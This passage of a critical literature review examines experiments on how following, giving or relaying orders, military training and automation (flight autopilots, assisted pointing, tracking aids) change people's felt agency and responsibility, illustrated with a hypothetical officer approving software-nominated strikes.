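This is good evidence against blame avoidance as an explanation of the time estimates, because agents had nothing to be blamed for on the harmless trials. But harm may still have made some difference. In the first experiment, the test of whether orders had a different effect on harmful and harmless trials was inconclusive (p = 0.099). In the second, the degrees of freedom imply that this analysis used only 17 people, presumably because the other three never gave a shock when free to choose. Other researchers can't check the point from the public data, because *Data for "Coercion changes the sense of agency in the human brain"* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) contains only each participant's average for each condition.

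The harmless trials also can't rule out the effects of things that happened on every coerced trial. The experimenter stood close to the agent, watched her and spoke to her, but did none of these in the free-choice block. The researchers are right that excitement or distraction caused by harming someone can't explain their result, but being watched might be stressful whatever the order. On the pacemaker account of time perception, stress could speed up the internal pulses and make any interval seem longer, whereas distraction should shorten estimates. The pushed-finger block can't rule out the stress explanation because nobody gave orders in it.

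Another problem is that every agent did the free-choice block before the coerced one. The researchers chose this sequence because they worried that agents who had already received orders would copy those orders when choosing freely. But if estimates lengthened during a session because of boredom or fatigue, the change would look like an effect of orders.

### Later versions of the experiment

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, varied the order of the blocks and had a third volunteer give the orders instead of the experimenter. The agents' estimates still rose, from 437 ms to 487 ms. (That study was mainly about the people giving the orders, who belong to the next section.)

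A Utrecht University team that shared no members with the original group ran a more independent test, reported in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024). The team suspected that swapping roles made the free choices less free, because agents who had just been victims might retaliate, so participants were always agents. They were tested online during the pandemic, with a fictitious victim who could lose money. The experimenter left the video call before the task began, and a recorded male voice gave the orders. Half the participants began with the free block and half with the forced one.

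The 42 people in the analysis gave estimates averaging 348 ms when free and 370 ms when forced (p = 0.002), regardless of which block came first or whether they took money. The effect was in the same direction as in 2016 but about a third of the size. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, since the statistical model allowed for differences in participants' average estimates but not in how much orders affected them. Participants who began with forced trials took money on 14% of their free trials, compared with 36% for those who began with free trials. The groups were small and individuals varied enormously, but this suggests the 2016 team was right to worry that orders could influence later free choices.

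The Utrecht study has its own weaknesses. The researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the victim was real. The voice played only on forced trials, so those trials still contained an extra event. Only the key named in the order worked on those trials, so participants could not disobey, and the experiment tested the removal of a choice more than obedience.

In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) played a recorded instruction on every trial, so that coerced trials did not contain an extra event. The agent heard "Give a shock" or "Don't give a shock" before a coerced trial and "You can decide" before a free one. She lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of the victim's hand in the next room. Among the 25 people analysed in the scanner, binding was essentially unchanged, at 72.6 ms with free choice and 74.0 ms under orders.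 Another 25, who had been the victims, then did the task outside the scanner, and their binding fell from 191.9 ms with free choice to 176.1 ms under orders. The researchers reported this fall as significant (p = 0.036) using a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07.

The researchers suggest that the scanner weakened the effect because the experimenter was in another room. They note that Milgram's participants were much more likely to disobey an experimenter who gave orders by telephone. They may be right, but the two groups' changes in binding differed by about 17 ms, with a standard error of about 13 ms, which is not enough to establish that the scanner had any effect.

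The other independent study, *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, comes from Hunan Normal University in China. Participants earned money by giving what they thought were shocks to a stranger, and then heard a pleasant or an unpleasant sound. In the coerced blocks, a red frame on the screen meant they had to give the shock or the experiment would end. Orders had no significant overall effect on the interval estimates of the 27 people analysed, or on their N1. With a pleasant sound, estimates were 372 ms in the free blocks and 371 ms in the coerced blocks. With an unpleasant sound, they were 373 ms and 397 ms.

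So orders may have weakened binding only when the result sounded bad, which would conflict with the 2016 claim that only the setting matters, but the design makes it hard to tell. The red frame appeared on only half of the trials in the coerced blocks, yet participants gave shocks on about two thirds of the trials in those blocks, so they evidently had some freedom when the frame was absent. Averaging the two kinds of trial would dilute any effect of the order.

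| Experiment | People analysed | How the order came | Extra estimated time under orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first | 58 | Experimenter standing beside the agent | 67 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second | 20 | Experimenter standing beside the agent | 59 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018 | 35 | Another volunteer standing beside the agent | 50 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | 25 | Recorded voice | −1 ms |
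| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside it | 25 | Recorded voice | 16 ms |
| *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* | 27 | Red frame on a screen | 11 ms |
| Akyüz and colleagues | 42 | Recorded voice | 21 ms |

The large effects come only from experiments in which a person stood beside the agent and gave the orders. When the orders came from a recording or a signal on a screen, the effect was about 20 ms or less. A commander's physical presence may weaken the sense of agency, or it may change people's perception of time for some other reason, so that only a small effect of the order itself remains when the commander is absent. The studies also differed in their samples, equipment and kinds of harm, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. None is large enough to measure an effect of 10 or 20 ms very precisely.

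Participants' explicit ratings of their own agency were lower under orders in every study that reported them. Responsibility ratings dropped from 89% to 41% in the 2018 experiment. In the scanner study, they dropped from about 855 to 316 on a sliding scale, even though binding did not change. In the Chinese study, participants rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 when free and 3.8 when coerced. The Utrecht participants rated their autonomy on a nine-point scale at 6.0 when free and 2.5 when instructed, though the question comes close to asking whether they had noticed the instructions.

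People who harm others on orders reliably say they are less responsible, and their time estimates probably shift a little too. The lower ratings could be accurate judgements rather than symptoms of a distorted feeling. If the experimenter chose the shock and the agent only delivered it, the agent did contribute less to the decision, and it would be odd for her to claim as much responsibility as if she had decided alone.

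### Why some people kept their sense of agency

The 2021 team also used the brain scans to look for activity that went with differences in how orders affected participants' binding. Orders did not change binding on average, but some participants' binding fell considerably under orders while others' held steady or rose.

Participants who kept more of their binding under orders showed relatively more activity in the medial frontal gyrus during coerced trials than during free ones. This region is on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, close to an area involved in choosing voluntary actions. Participants whose responsibility ratings fell less showed the same pattern. People whose ratings fell more also tended to lose more binding, though this correlation was modest (r = 0.38).

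Earlier studies linked this region to resolving conflicts between two plans of action and to holding back an action one was about to take. Caspar and colleagues propose that some participants felt a conflict between the order and their wish to act on their own choices, and that the effort of dealing with it preserved their sense of agency. On this account, people who keep their sense of agency are not simply agreeing with the order. The orders to shock or not varied at random, so nobody could have wanted to follow every one.

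The idea is plausible, but this experiment did not test it directly. The same region takes part in several mental processes, so its activity can't show which one was happening, and the researchers did not measure conflict in any other way. They also point out that binding scores are only relative, so someone whose binding seems to drop under orders might instead have had unusually strong binding when free to choose.

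The differences between individuals are also noisy. Each person's score compared 48 free trials with 48 coerced ones, and single estimates varied by about 155 ms. By a rough calculation, about two fifths of the variation between people would have appeared even if orders affected everyone identically. A participant who seemed to keep her sense of agency in one session might well seem to lose it in the next.

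We also don't know whether a preserved sense of agency helps people refuse. Participants in the scanner disobeyed on an average of 1.4 of 48 coerced trials. The researchers excluded one person who systematically pressed the opposite key in the last part of the experiment, and that person's data might have been the most informative.

### How much of this is about obedience?

Coercion in these studies is much milder than the word suggests. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar use the term only in an experimental sense. Participants receive orders and are not told that they may disobey, but nobody threatens them. The Chinese study did penalize refusal, but only by ending the experiment.

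The harm is also mild, as research ethics require. Victims consented, the researchers adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold, and the roles were often reversed. Agents in the first 2016 experiment freely chose to harm the victim on more than half of the trials, so the experimenters were often ordering them to do something they were willing to do anyway. We can't extrapolate from this to an order to kill. A soldier ordered to carry out a killing he found abhorrent might feel much less agency, or he might feel acutely that he was the one doing it. The 2016 paper says that reduced agency does not justify the defence of having only followed orders.

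An order also removes the choice between two options that the agent has in a free trial. Caspar and colleagues suggest that this may explain their result, citing evidence that people feel less agency when they have fewer actions to choose from.

*Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013) involved no orders to harm anyone. Participants pressed a key and heard a tone while watching a clock. They could choose among seven keys or among three, or had to press one particular key. By the paper's figures, binding was about 67 ms with seven keys, 30 ms with three and 12 ms with one. But these differences depend heavily on the baselines, in which people pressed a key and no tone followed. When a tone followed, people judged the time of the key press almost identically in all three conditions, with average errors between −11 and −13 ms. The errors differed only when there was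 no tone, ranging from −19 to −58 ms. Having more keys to choose from seems to have changed how people timed a key press on its own, which is not obviously related to agency over the tone.

Three later clock experiments, however, found no evidence that the strength of binding depended on how much freedom people had. In *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy* (2021), Antusch, Custers and colleagues gave participants no control, partial control or full control over which action to take and when, and binding appeared in every condition. *On how we experience ourselves as intentional agents* (2021), a Utrecht doctoral thesis, likewise reports that restricting people's autonomy affected their explicit experience but not their binding. This resembles the scanner result, in which people said they were much less responsible under orders although their time estimates didn't change.

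Le and Caspar compared orders that people obeyed with orders they refused. Participants who identified less with the experimenter showed more binding when they refused an order to give a shock than when they obeyed one. They heard an order in both cases, so hearing an order can't explain the difference. Deciding to refuse may have restored some of the feeling of choosing. But refusing also meant that the victim felt no pain, and participants decided for themselves when to refuse, so the choice wasn't the only difference between the trials.

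To help separate the effect of losing a choice from that of obeying a person, an experiment could have agents toss a coin before each trial to determine which key to press, with the same money and shocks at stake. If their estimates lengthened as much as they do under orders, losing the choice would be enough to explain the effect. None of the experiments in the table included this condition.

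## Does the effect hold for soldiers and for those who give the orders?

Nearly everyone in the experiments on orders was a civilian, usually a student, and the researchers were mostly interested in the person who pressed the key. Captain Lind, however, is a trained officer, and when she approves a strike she is telling a gun crew to fire. Orders might affect her less than they affect students, or more. Giving an order might also increase her own sense of agency if following it reduces the crew's.

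### Does the commander gain what the agent loses?

Caspar and colleagues (2018) describe two possibilities for the sense of agency that an agent loses when following orders. On the "socially optimistic" hypothesis, it passes to the commander, so at least one person still feels like the author of the harm. On the "socially pessimistic" hypothesis, neither person feels it, because the agent didn't choose the act and the commander didn't carry it out.

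Thirty-six women came to a Brussels laboratory in groups of three and took turns as agent, commander and victim. The task was much the same as in 2016, except that the commander was also a volunteer. She sat and watched while the agent chose freely. In the coerced block, she stood beside the agent and gave whatever orders she liked, and the two each earned five cents for every shock. She also estimated the delay between the agent's key press and the tone.

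Agents judged the delay to be 50 ms longer under orders, but commanders' estimates barely changed, averaging 475 ms when the commander only watched and 477 ms when she gave the orders. The Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference. On this measure, orders reduced agents' sense of agency without increasing commanders'. Women who chose freely as agents gave shorter estimates (437 ms) than women who chose freely as commanders (477 ms, p = 0.026).

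By contrast, commanders who gave orders rated their responsibility at 81.5% on average, not detectably below the 89% reported by agents who chose freely. The researchers suspect that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. But the time estimates may be the misleading measure, because agents moved a finger while commanders only spoke. If binding depends largely on making a movement and sensing its result, a commander could feel fully in charge and still show no binding.

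The researchers also found that women who scored higher on a questionnaire of psychopathic traits showed a larger gap between acting and commanding, but this was an exploratory result in a small sample. The paper is also inconsistent about which traits are involved. Its analysis links the gap to impulsivity and poor self-control, while its discussion attributes it to callousness, which the other half of the questionnaire measures.

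### Orders by keyboard

To remove the difference in movement, the researchers ran a second experiment with 33 more women, in which the commander also pressed a key. She sat at her own table and chose between a "shock" key and a "no shock" key. Her choice appeared as a written instruction on the agent's screen, the agent pressed a key in response, and the tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms later. The commander wore headphones so she couldn't hear the agent's key, and she now estimated the delay between her own key press and the tone.

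In one condition, agents had to carry out the commander's choice. In another, they had to follow the instruction on the screen, but the computer had scrambled it, so it matched the commander's choice only by chance. In the free-choice condition, the agent saw the commander's real instruction and could ignore it. The 31 women in the analysis gave these averages:

| Condition | Agent's felt responsibility | Commander's felt responsibility | Agent's interval estimate |
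|---|---|---|---|
| Agent may ignore the instruction | 83% | 42% | 372 ms |
| Agent must follow the commander's choice | 37% | 90% | 413 ms |
| Agent must follow a scrambled choice | 36% | 64% | 411 ms |

The agents' estimates are relevant to the dispute over why orders lengthen perceived time. An instruction appeared on every trial in every condition, so the arrival of an instruction alone can't explain the 41 ms difference. Nobody stood beside the agent or spoke to her, yet the effect was larger than in the experiments that used a recorded voice or a red frame. This weakens the suggestion that a large effect requires a commander beside the agent, though the commander was in the same room, which may matter.

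Commanders' errors in judging the delay did not differ detectably between the three conditions. Caspar and her colleagues conclude that people do not feel a full sense of agency when they choose an outcome but leave someone else to bring it about.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. The commander's interval included the time the agent took to read the instruction and respond, which made it longer and more variable than the agent's. The researchers answer that other studies have found binding at delays of up to four seconds. But when the computer scrambled the commanders' choices and left them with no control over the outcome, their time estimates did not change, although their responsibility ratings fell by 26 points. Commanders may have felt equally little agency in all three conditions, or time estimates may be unable to measure agency when the interval includes another person's reaction.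 The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no condition in which the commander's own key press delivered the shock.

In both experiments, every woman played all three roles and knew in advance that she would. The researchers point out that this may have diffused the feeling of responsibility more than a permanent hierarchy would. The commanders were also students who held the position for a few minutes, had no training in command and answered to nobody afterwards.

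### Cadets, officers and privates

People who give and take orders for a living might respond differently. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues tested this with the Royal Military Academy in Belgium in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). They gave pairs of men much the same task as in 2016.

The first of the paper's two studies compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. Half of each group took orders from a senior captain in uniform and the other half from a scientist in civilian clothes. The experimenter's status made no detectable difference, even among the cadets. The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates, who all took orders from the captain. The senior cadets had become lieutenants after about five years of officer training, and the privates had served for about as long.

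The researchers converted each man's time estimates into z-scores by subtracting his own average and dividing by his standard deviation. A negative score means an interval seemed shorter than usual to him, which they took as a sign of more agency. They also recorded the auditory N1.

| Group | Time estimates, free choice and under orders (z-scores) | N1, free choice and under orders (microvolts) |
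|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | −0.17 and 0.11 | Smaller under orders, as in the junior cadets |
| Junior cadets, first study | −0.03, no detectable change under orders | Smaller under orders |
| Junior cadets, second study | No detectable change under orders | −10.3 and −7.7 |
| Senior cadets | −0.13 and 0.09 | −10.9 and −10.7 |
| Privates | −0.01, no detectable change under orders | −7.8 and −6.9 |

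The groups affected by orders differed between the two measures. Civilians and senior cadets judged the delay to be longer under orders, while junior cadets and privates did not. The N1 shrank under orders in civilians and junior cadets but stayed large in senior cadets and small in privates. The paper interprets these results to mean that life in a strict hierarchy lowers the sense of agency even when people are free to choose, and that officer training restores it.

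The z-scores are a poor basis for the first half of that claim. If one man estimates every delay at 300 ms in both blocks and another always estimates 450 ms, the first may have much stronger binding. But centring each man's estimates on his own average gives both men a score of zero in both blocks. A score near zero under free choice therefore shows mainly that orders made little difference to the junior cadets, not whether their sense of agency was weak or strong in both blocks. The civilians' two averages don't cancel out exactly, so the scores may retain a trace of each man's overall level, but hardly enough to show which it was.

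The senior cadets are the relevant group for an officer like Lind, and the paper's description of their agency as "enhanced" could mislead. Their time estimates suggest more agency than the privates' only when they were free to choose. Under orders, the groups did not differ detectably. Orders still reduced the cadets' binding despite their officer training, seemingly much as they did in civilians. The cadets' N1 was maintained under orders, but that may reflect attention to the tone as much as agency, and the evidence that orders affected the groups' N1 differently was marginal (p just under 0.06).

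### What a comparison of ranks can show about training

The 2020 studies are cross-sectional, so they compare different people at one time instead of following the same people through their careers. The researchers suggest that new cadets first dampen their sense of agency to fit in and then recover it as they become officers, but they did not observe any cadet going through this sequence.

Privates and senior cadets differ in much more than training. The senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates need only an elementary school certificate to join the army, and the N1 tends to be larger in people with more education. Caspar and her co-authors reply that junior and senior cadets had similar N1 responses when free to choose, although the seniors had studied for five more years. That is a fair answer about years of study, but it doesn't address whatever led some men to the academy and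 others to the ranks.

They also tested whether selection could explain the senior cadets' results. If cadets with a strong sense of agency are more likely to stay, the junior cadets who stayed should have had a stronger sense of agency than those who left. Instead, those who stayed had a weaker one, which counts against that explanation. But the comparison covers only early dropout and can't detect differences between one year's intake and another's.

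For the first study, the researchers recruited the junior cadets at the very beginning of their training, so that the pairs wouldn't know each other well. If these men already responded differently from civilians, either the military environment had changed them very quickly or the difference existed before they enlisted. The researchers checked for such differences and found that the cadets were less impulsive and more inclined to favour social dominance, but neither trait predicted how orders affected them. The cadets were also about three years younger than the civilian students.

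The comparison shows that the groups' time estimates responded slightly differently to orders. In the second study, the test for this difference gave p = 0.044. The paper calls its suggestions about training "only tentative". CRCN, the Brussels research centre where several of the researchers work, was less cautious in its announcement, *Military members can learn to strengthen their sense of agency*. Showing that they can learn this would require testing the same cadets in their first year and again when they become lieutenants, alongside civilian students over the same five years.

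### The 2025 brain-imaging study

Five years later, the Brussels and Ghent researchers scanned the brains of military and civilian participants for *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (Caspar, Rovai and colleagues, 2025). Participants acted both as agents and as commanders, either choosing freely whether to inflict a mild shock or following orders. Binding was weaker under orders in both roles. So a commander who had to give a particular order apparently felt less agency than one who chose it, which matters for anyone in the middle of a chain of command.

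Activity in several brain regions, including parts of the frontal and occipital lobes, correlated with binding. None of these regions differed between soldiers and civilians after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons a brain scan involves. They infer that people's daily environment has little influence on how the brain handles moral decisions.

Nineteen officer cadets and 24 civilians are too few to support that inference. By a standard calculation, groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.86 standard deviations. The 2020 team reported a gap of 0.66 between junior cadets and students who chose freely, and a study this small would miss a gap of that size almost half the time, even with a single uncorrected test. The finding also concerns brain activity, and two groups could show similar activity but differ in how much agency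 they felt.

The two studies may not conflict. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, suggests in Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, which carries the funder's press release, that a "mere executant" might have responded differently. The release stresses that the military participants were officers trained to take responsibility for their actions. In the 2020 study, the officers with the most training had also responded much like civilians. The imaging study included no privates, so it cannot show whether they would have done the same.

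A larger comparison also gave mixed results. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, told 53 third- and fourth-year officer cadets and 56 civilians to shock or spare a victim, and made it clear that they could refuse. Cadets refused less often. When the researchers used z-scores, cadets showed weaker binding than civilians on the trials where they disobeyed. When they scored the same estimates as errors in milliseconds, the groups did not differ, and Bayes factors did not support a difference with either method. The experiment had no free-choice block, so it can't test the 2020 claim that junior soldiers feel less agency even when they are free to choose.

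There is some evidence that orders weaken binding about as much in trained officers as in civilians, and no good evidence that they affect officers less. The evidence on ordinary soldiers comes from only 27 privates.

### People who pass orders on

An approver neither proposes a target nor fires at it. In that respect she is closer to an intermediary, who passes an instruction from one person to another, than to the agent or the commander in the 2018 study. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues tested the intermediary's position directly in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022).

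As in the 2021 scanner study, participants watched live video of a victim's hand, and a recorded voice either told them whether to give a shock or left the choice to them. This time they pressed a button to send the order to an agent, whom they also watched, and the agent pressed a button to carry it out. As commanders, they chose the order, and the agent was either a human or a simple mechanical device that the researchers call a robot. As intermediaries, they had to relay the experimenter's order to a human.

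The researchers ran the task with 40 participants in a scanner and with 48 wearing scalp electrodes. They measured binding only in the electrode version.

| | Commander of a robot | Commander of a human | Intermediary with a human agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility, scanner study | 82% | 81% | 56% |
| Felt responsibility, electrode study | 86% | 76% | 56% |
| Binding, electrode study | No difference | No difference | No difference |

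People who relayed an order felt considerably less responsible than people who had chosen it, but they still felt some responsibility. They rated their responsibility at 56%, compared with an average of about 40% for agents who pressed the key under orders in the 2018 experiments. The two figures come from different laboratories and rating scales, so the gap may mean little.

The Bayes factor of 0.036 appears to be strong evidence against any effect of the condition on binding, but the measure has the same weakness as in the keyboard experiment of 2018. The participant's interval ran from her own button press to the tone, so it included the agent's reaction. Because nobody in this study delivered the shocks directly, we also can't tell whether commanders and intermediaries felt equally little agency or equally much. The analysis covered only 28 of the 48 participants. Some of the others had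 given poor time estimates, and 14 had sent almost no shocks or almost nothing but shocks in at least one condition. Those 14 probably included the people with the firmest views about what they were doing.

The result also fits poorly with the 2025 imaging study, which found weaker binding in commanders under orders than in commanders who chose freely. I would put little weight on either result until someone repeats the comparison with a larger sample.

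In the scanner study, the brain's response to seeing the victim in pain did not differ detectably between the three conditions. The researchers acknowledge that, with 23 people in that analysis, they could have detected only a large difference. They then compared these participants with people in an earlier experiment who had pressed the shock button themselves. Free agents responded more strongly than intermediaries to the sight of a shock. Being an intermediary may blunt the reaction to someone's pain, though the comparison is between different people in different experiments.

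The robot results are relevant because Lind's approval may go straight to a machine. In the electrode study, commanders felt more responsible when a robot carried out their orders than when a human did, and their brains responded more strongly to the victim's shock. The researchers had predicted a similar result because people can share responsibility with another person but not with a device. In the scanner study, however, the ratings for robot and human were nearly identical. If the effect is real, automating the last step of a strike could leave the approver feeling more responsible, while automating the first step might leave them feeling less responsible. The experiment had no condition in which participants relayed someone else's instruction to a robot, the closest match to approving a software nomination that automatically sends a fire order.

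In each version of the experiment, ten participants refused to pass on some of the orders to give a shock. An approver is at least as free to refuse, since rejecting bad nominations is part of her job.

### A chain of several people

Together, these results raise the worrying possibility that each person in a chain of command feels that the act belongs to somebody else. Agents feel less agency because they didn't choose, commanders show no sign of gaining any, and intermediaries feel less responsible than commanders. Caspar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person's key press prompted another person to press a key, and neither person showed binding with the final outcome. They also cite a variation of Milgram's experiment in which obedience rose from 65% to 92.5% when somebody else administered the punishment.

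The ratings in the keyboard experiment suggest that when one woman gave orders to another, felt responsibility moved to whoever made the decision rather than disappearing. The agent's and commander's ratings add up to 125 points when the agent was free to ignore the instruction and 127 when she had to follow it. Such ratings aren't shares of a fixed total, and the researchers did not add them up, but the pattern is fairly clear.

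When the computer scrambled the commander's choice, the total fell to 100. The commander's rating dropped and the agent's did not rise, so some of the responsibility people had felt for the shocks was no longer felt by anyone. A program that shuffles instructions at random is a very poor model of one that identifies rocket launchers, and these agents had no right to refuse. Still, this was the only condition in these experiments in which a machine, not a person, determined what the agent had to do.

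Not being identifiable may matter too. Women who were free to choose gave an average of 36 shocks out of 60 in the keyboard experiment, compared with 29 in the experiment where the commander only sat and watched. The researchers speculate that agents hid behind the commander's instructions, because the victim couldn't see the screen and didn't know who had decided on a shock. They proposed this after seeing the result, and the two experiments used different women. But people hit by a strike are even less able to tell which person in the chain chose them.

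None of these experiments measured a commander, an intermediary and an agent together, let alone a chain as long as Lind's, with an analyst, a colleague checking for civilians, a lawyer and a gun crew. The experimenters also told each participant who was deciding, which is often open to interpretation in a headquarters. If Lind sees the strike as her own decision, informed by the software and her staff, she is closest to the commanders, who rated their own responsibility at 80 to 90%. If she thinks the analyst and the model have already decided and she is passing the target along, she is closer to the intermediaries, who rated theirs at 56%. Her job title and the button are the same in both cases. A night with forty nominations to clear could easily push her from the first view to the second.

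## Does automation weaken the feeling when nobody gives an order?

Captain Lind's software can make a choice for her, even though it can't order her to do anything. If orders weaken people's sense of agency because they take away the choice, automation could weaken it too.

Pilots worried about automation's effect on their sense of control long before anyone tested it. In a 1988 chapter on pilot control, S. Baron wrote that automation raises the question of whether the human or the machine is in control. Berberian and colleagues, who quote the passage in their review of supervision tasks, suggest that a weakened sense of agency may be one reason people who only supervise a machine struggle to take over when it fails.

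### The flight simulator

In a 2012 experiment, Berberian and colleagues tested 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at flying. On each trial, an aircraft followed a set path across a navigation display until a second aircraft, circled in red, appeared in its way. The autopilot had four settings, each automating one more step than the last. Under full operator control, the participant chose a heading, dialled it in and engaged it. At the second setting, automatic decision, the software chose the heading and the participant did the rest. Under full automatic control, the participant just watched.

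A green light and a short sound marked the moment of engagement. After a delay of 750, 1500 or 2250 ms, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Under full automatic control, participants pressed no key, so they estimated the delay between the green light and the message. Each setting had its own block of nine trials, and the blocks came in random order. After each block, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

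Estimates grew longer and ratings fell each time the software took over another step. The paper shows the averages only in a chart, but it reports that each of these changes was significant at p < 0.01.

The most informative comparison is between full operator control and automatic decision. In both settings the participant turned the wheel and pressed the button, and the interval ran from that press to the same message. The only difference was that participants didn't choose the heading under automatic decision, yet they judged the delay to be longer. A difference in movement can't explain that result, but it could explain why estimates were longest when participants only watched.

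A difference in attention might explain a difference in time estimates. Somebody who has just picked a heading probably wants to see whether it works, so she has less attention to spare for judging time. On the pacemaker account, that alone would shorten her estimates, regardless of her sense of agency.

The results at different delays also fit this explanation. The autopilot setting strongly affected estimates of the two longer delays but had no detectable effect at 750 ms. Berberian and his co-authors propose that binding works within a "window of opportunity" that depends on the task. But a change in attention or in the speed of an internal clock would also change estimates of long delays by more milliseconds than estimates of short ones.

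Within each participant, estimates and ratings had an average correlation of −0.84 across the four settings. The researchers take this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. Ratings of boredom might have correlated with the estimates just as well.

The ratings fell simply because participants contributed less. A participant who watched an autopilot carry out every step was right to say that she had not caused the manoeuvre. The researchers note that the judgements followed "the facts of agency".

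### When the machine helps with the movement

In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012), participants chose a target and a computer helped them reach it. Two identical green targets appeared, one on each side of a starting area, and participants moved a mouse pointer to whichever they liked. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearer target, as if by gravity. With mild or medium help, it pulled only while the participant was moving the mouse. With high help, the pointer sped to the target as soon as it left the starting area, even if the participant's hand stopped. A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 ms after the pointer hit the target, and participants estimated the delay.

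The 24 people in the analysis underestimated the delay by 17 ms on average without help and by 16 ms with mild help. They overestimated it by 10 ms with medium help and by 5 ms with high help. The researchers had expected a gradual change, but the only detectable difference between neighbouring levels was between mild and medium help (p < 0.01). They suggest there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help people without reducing their sense of agency.

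A single 26 ms jump is weak evidence for a tipping point. The overall test for an effect of help gave p = 0.05, and the estimates at each level had standard deviations of 70 to 86 ms. Estimates were also slightly shorter with high help than with medium help, although participants did less of the steering. Coyle and his co-authors treat a negative error as a sign of strong agency and a positive one as a sign of its loss, but without a baseline, only the differences between levels can be interpreted. Participants also didn't rate their control, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed any loss.

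A little automated help seemed to raise people's ratings of their own control in a study from Japan. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had participants use a joystick to keep a thin cursor in the middle of a white bar that moved unpredictably across the screen and kept changing width. Participants were not told that a computer was altering the cursor's position. At 33% automation, it removed a third of the distance between the cursor and the middle of the bar. At full automation, the cursor followed the bar perfectly whatever the participant did. In some conditions, the computer made tracking worse by adding 33% or 66% to the error. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed.

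Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. In the first, ratings of control were higher at 33% automation than when the joystick fully controlled the cursor (p < 0.01). At 66% they did not differ detectably from manual control, and at full automation they were lower. The second experiment searched for the level at which the ratings turned:

| Automation | Rating of control, compared with manual control |
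|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% | No detectable difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No detectable difference |
| 95% | Lower (p = 0.04) |
| Full | Lower in both experiments |

The drop in ratings therefore came somewhere between 90% and 95% automation. According to the paper's summary, automation strengthened the sense of agency until it exceeded 90%. This slightly overstates the result, because ratings were detectably above those for manual control only at 33%. Participants' ratings of their own performance stayed well above those for manual control at every level at which automation helped, and were highest at full automation, even though participants felt less in control there.

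Surprisingly, people felt about as much in control when the computer removed 90% of their errors as when they did everything themselves. This may be because nobody had told them about the automation. But Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which people felt more control with a computer's help even after the researchers had told them about it. In an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, a computer kept a dot from moving away from its goal without participants noticing, and they reported more control over the dot than when it responded to every key press.

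In an earlier study, Berberian and colleagues had participants play a simple video game in which they shared control with a robot that avoided obstacles on its own. Participants had 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over the robot. Their feeling of control depended on both their share of the authority and how well the task went. It did not change when the robot took one second to respond to commands instead of 400 ms, or when the display showed what the automation was about to do.

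A person's feeling of control can rise while their actual control falls. An officer whose software quietly corrects her mistakes might feel more in command of the outcome than one who works without it. This may not carry over to target approval, though. Ueda's participants moved the joystick continuously and saw the cursor respond at once, and the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second. That is much more like steering a drone than pressing a button and waiting four minutes for a shell to land. Ueda and her co-authors expect the turning point to depend on the equipment. They suggest that someone steering a tanker, which responds slowly and unpredictably, might still feel in control at levels of automation above 90%.

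Ratings and time estimates can only be collected after a person has finished acting, which makes them awkward to use during real work. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) proposes an alternative measure for people who share control with a robot, a "disagreement angle" that software can calculate during the task. The measure draws on the theory that people feel agency when what happens matches what they predicted. It does not measure agency in a person who approves a plan without moving anything.

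### When the machine prompts the person to act

Software can also influence when people act, without choosing an option or carrying it out. *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) tested this online with 180 people, using three versions of a task. Some participants pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone between 1.25 and 2.25 seconds later. Others pressed it after the computer alerted them. For the rest, the computer triggered the tone without a key press. All participants then reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar once to start it and once to end it.

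On average, people who pressed freely underestimated the interval by 29 ms. Those who responded to an alert overestimated it by 31 ms, and those who left everything to the computer overestimated it by 84 ms. Automation had an overall effect (p = 0.002) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants.

It is less certain that the alert alone made a difference. The averages for free and alerted presses were 60 ms apart, but the standard deviations were around 400 ms. By a rough calculation, the reported p-value of less than 0.001 is only possible if the test treated every trial as independent, although each person contributed about 18 trials. The alert also added an event just before the key press, which could have changed how long the following interval seemed.

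To add mental load, the researchers also had participants remember either two or eight letters on each trial while they did the timing task. The extra letters had no detectable effect on people who pressed freely or on those who only listened. Among people who responded to an alert, the error rose from 2 ms with two letters to 61 ms with eight (p = 0.011). *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), a journal article by the same researchers, used shorter delays of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and reported that binding weakened with more automation and with a heavier mental load.

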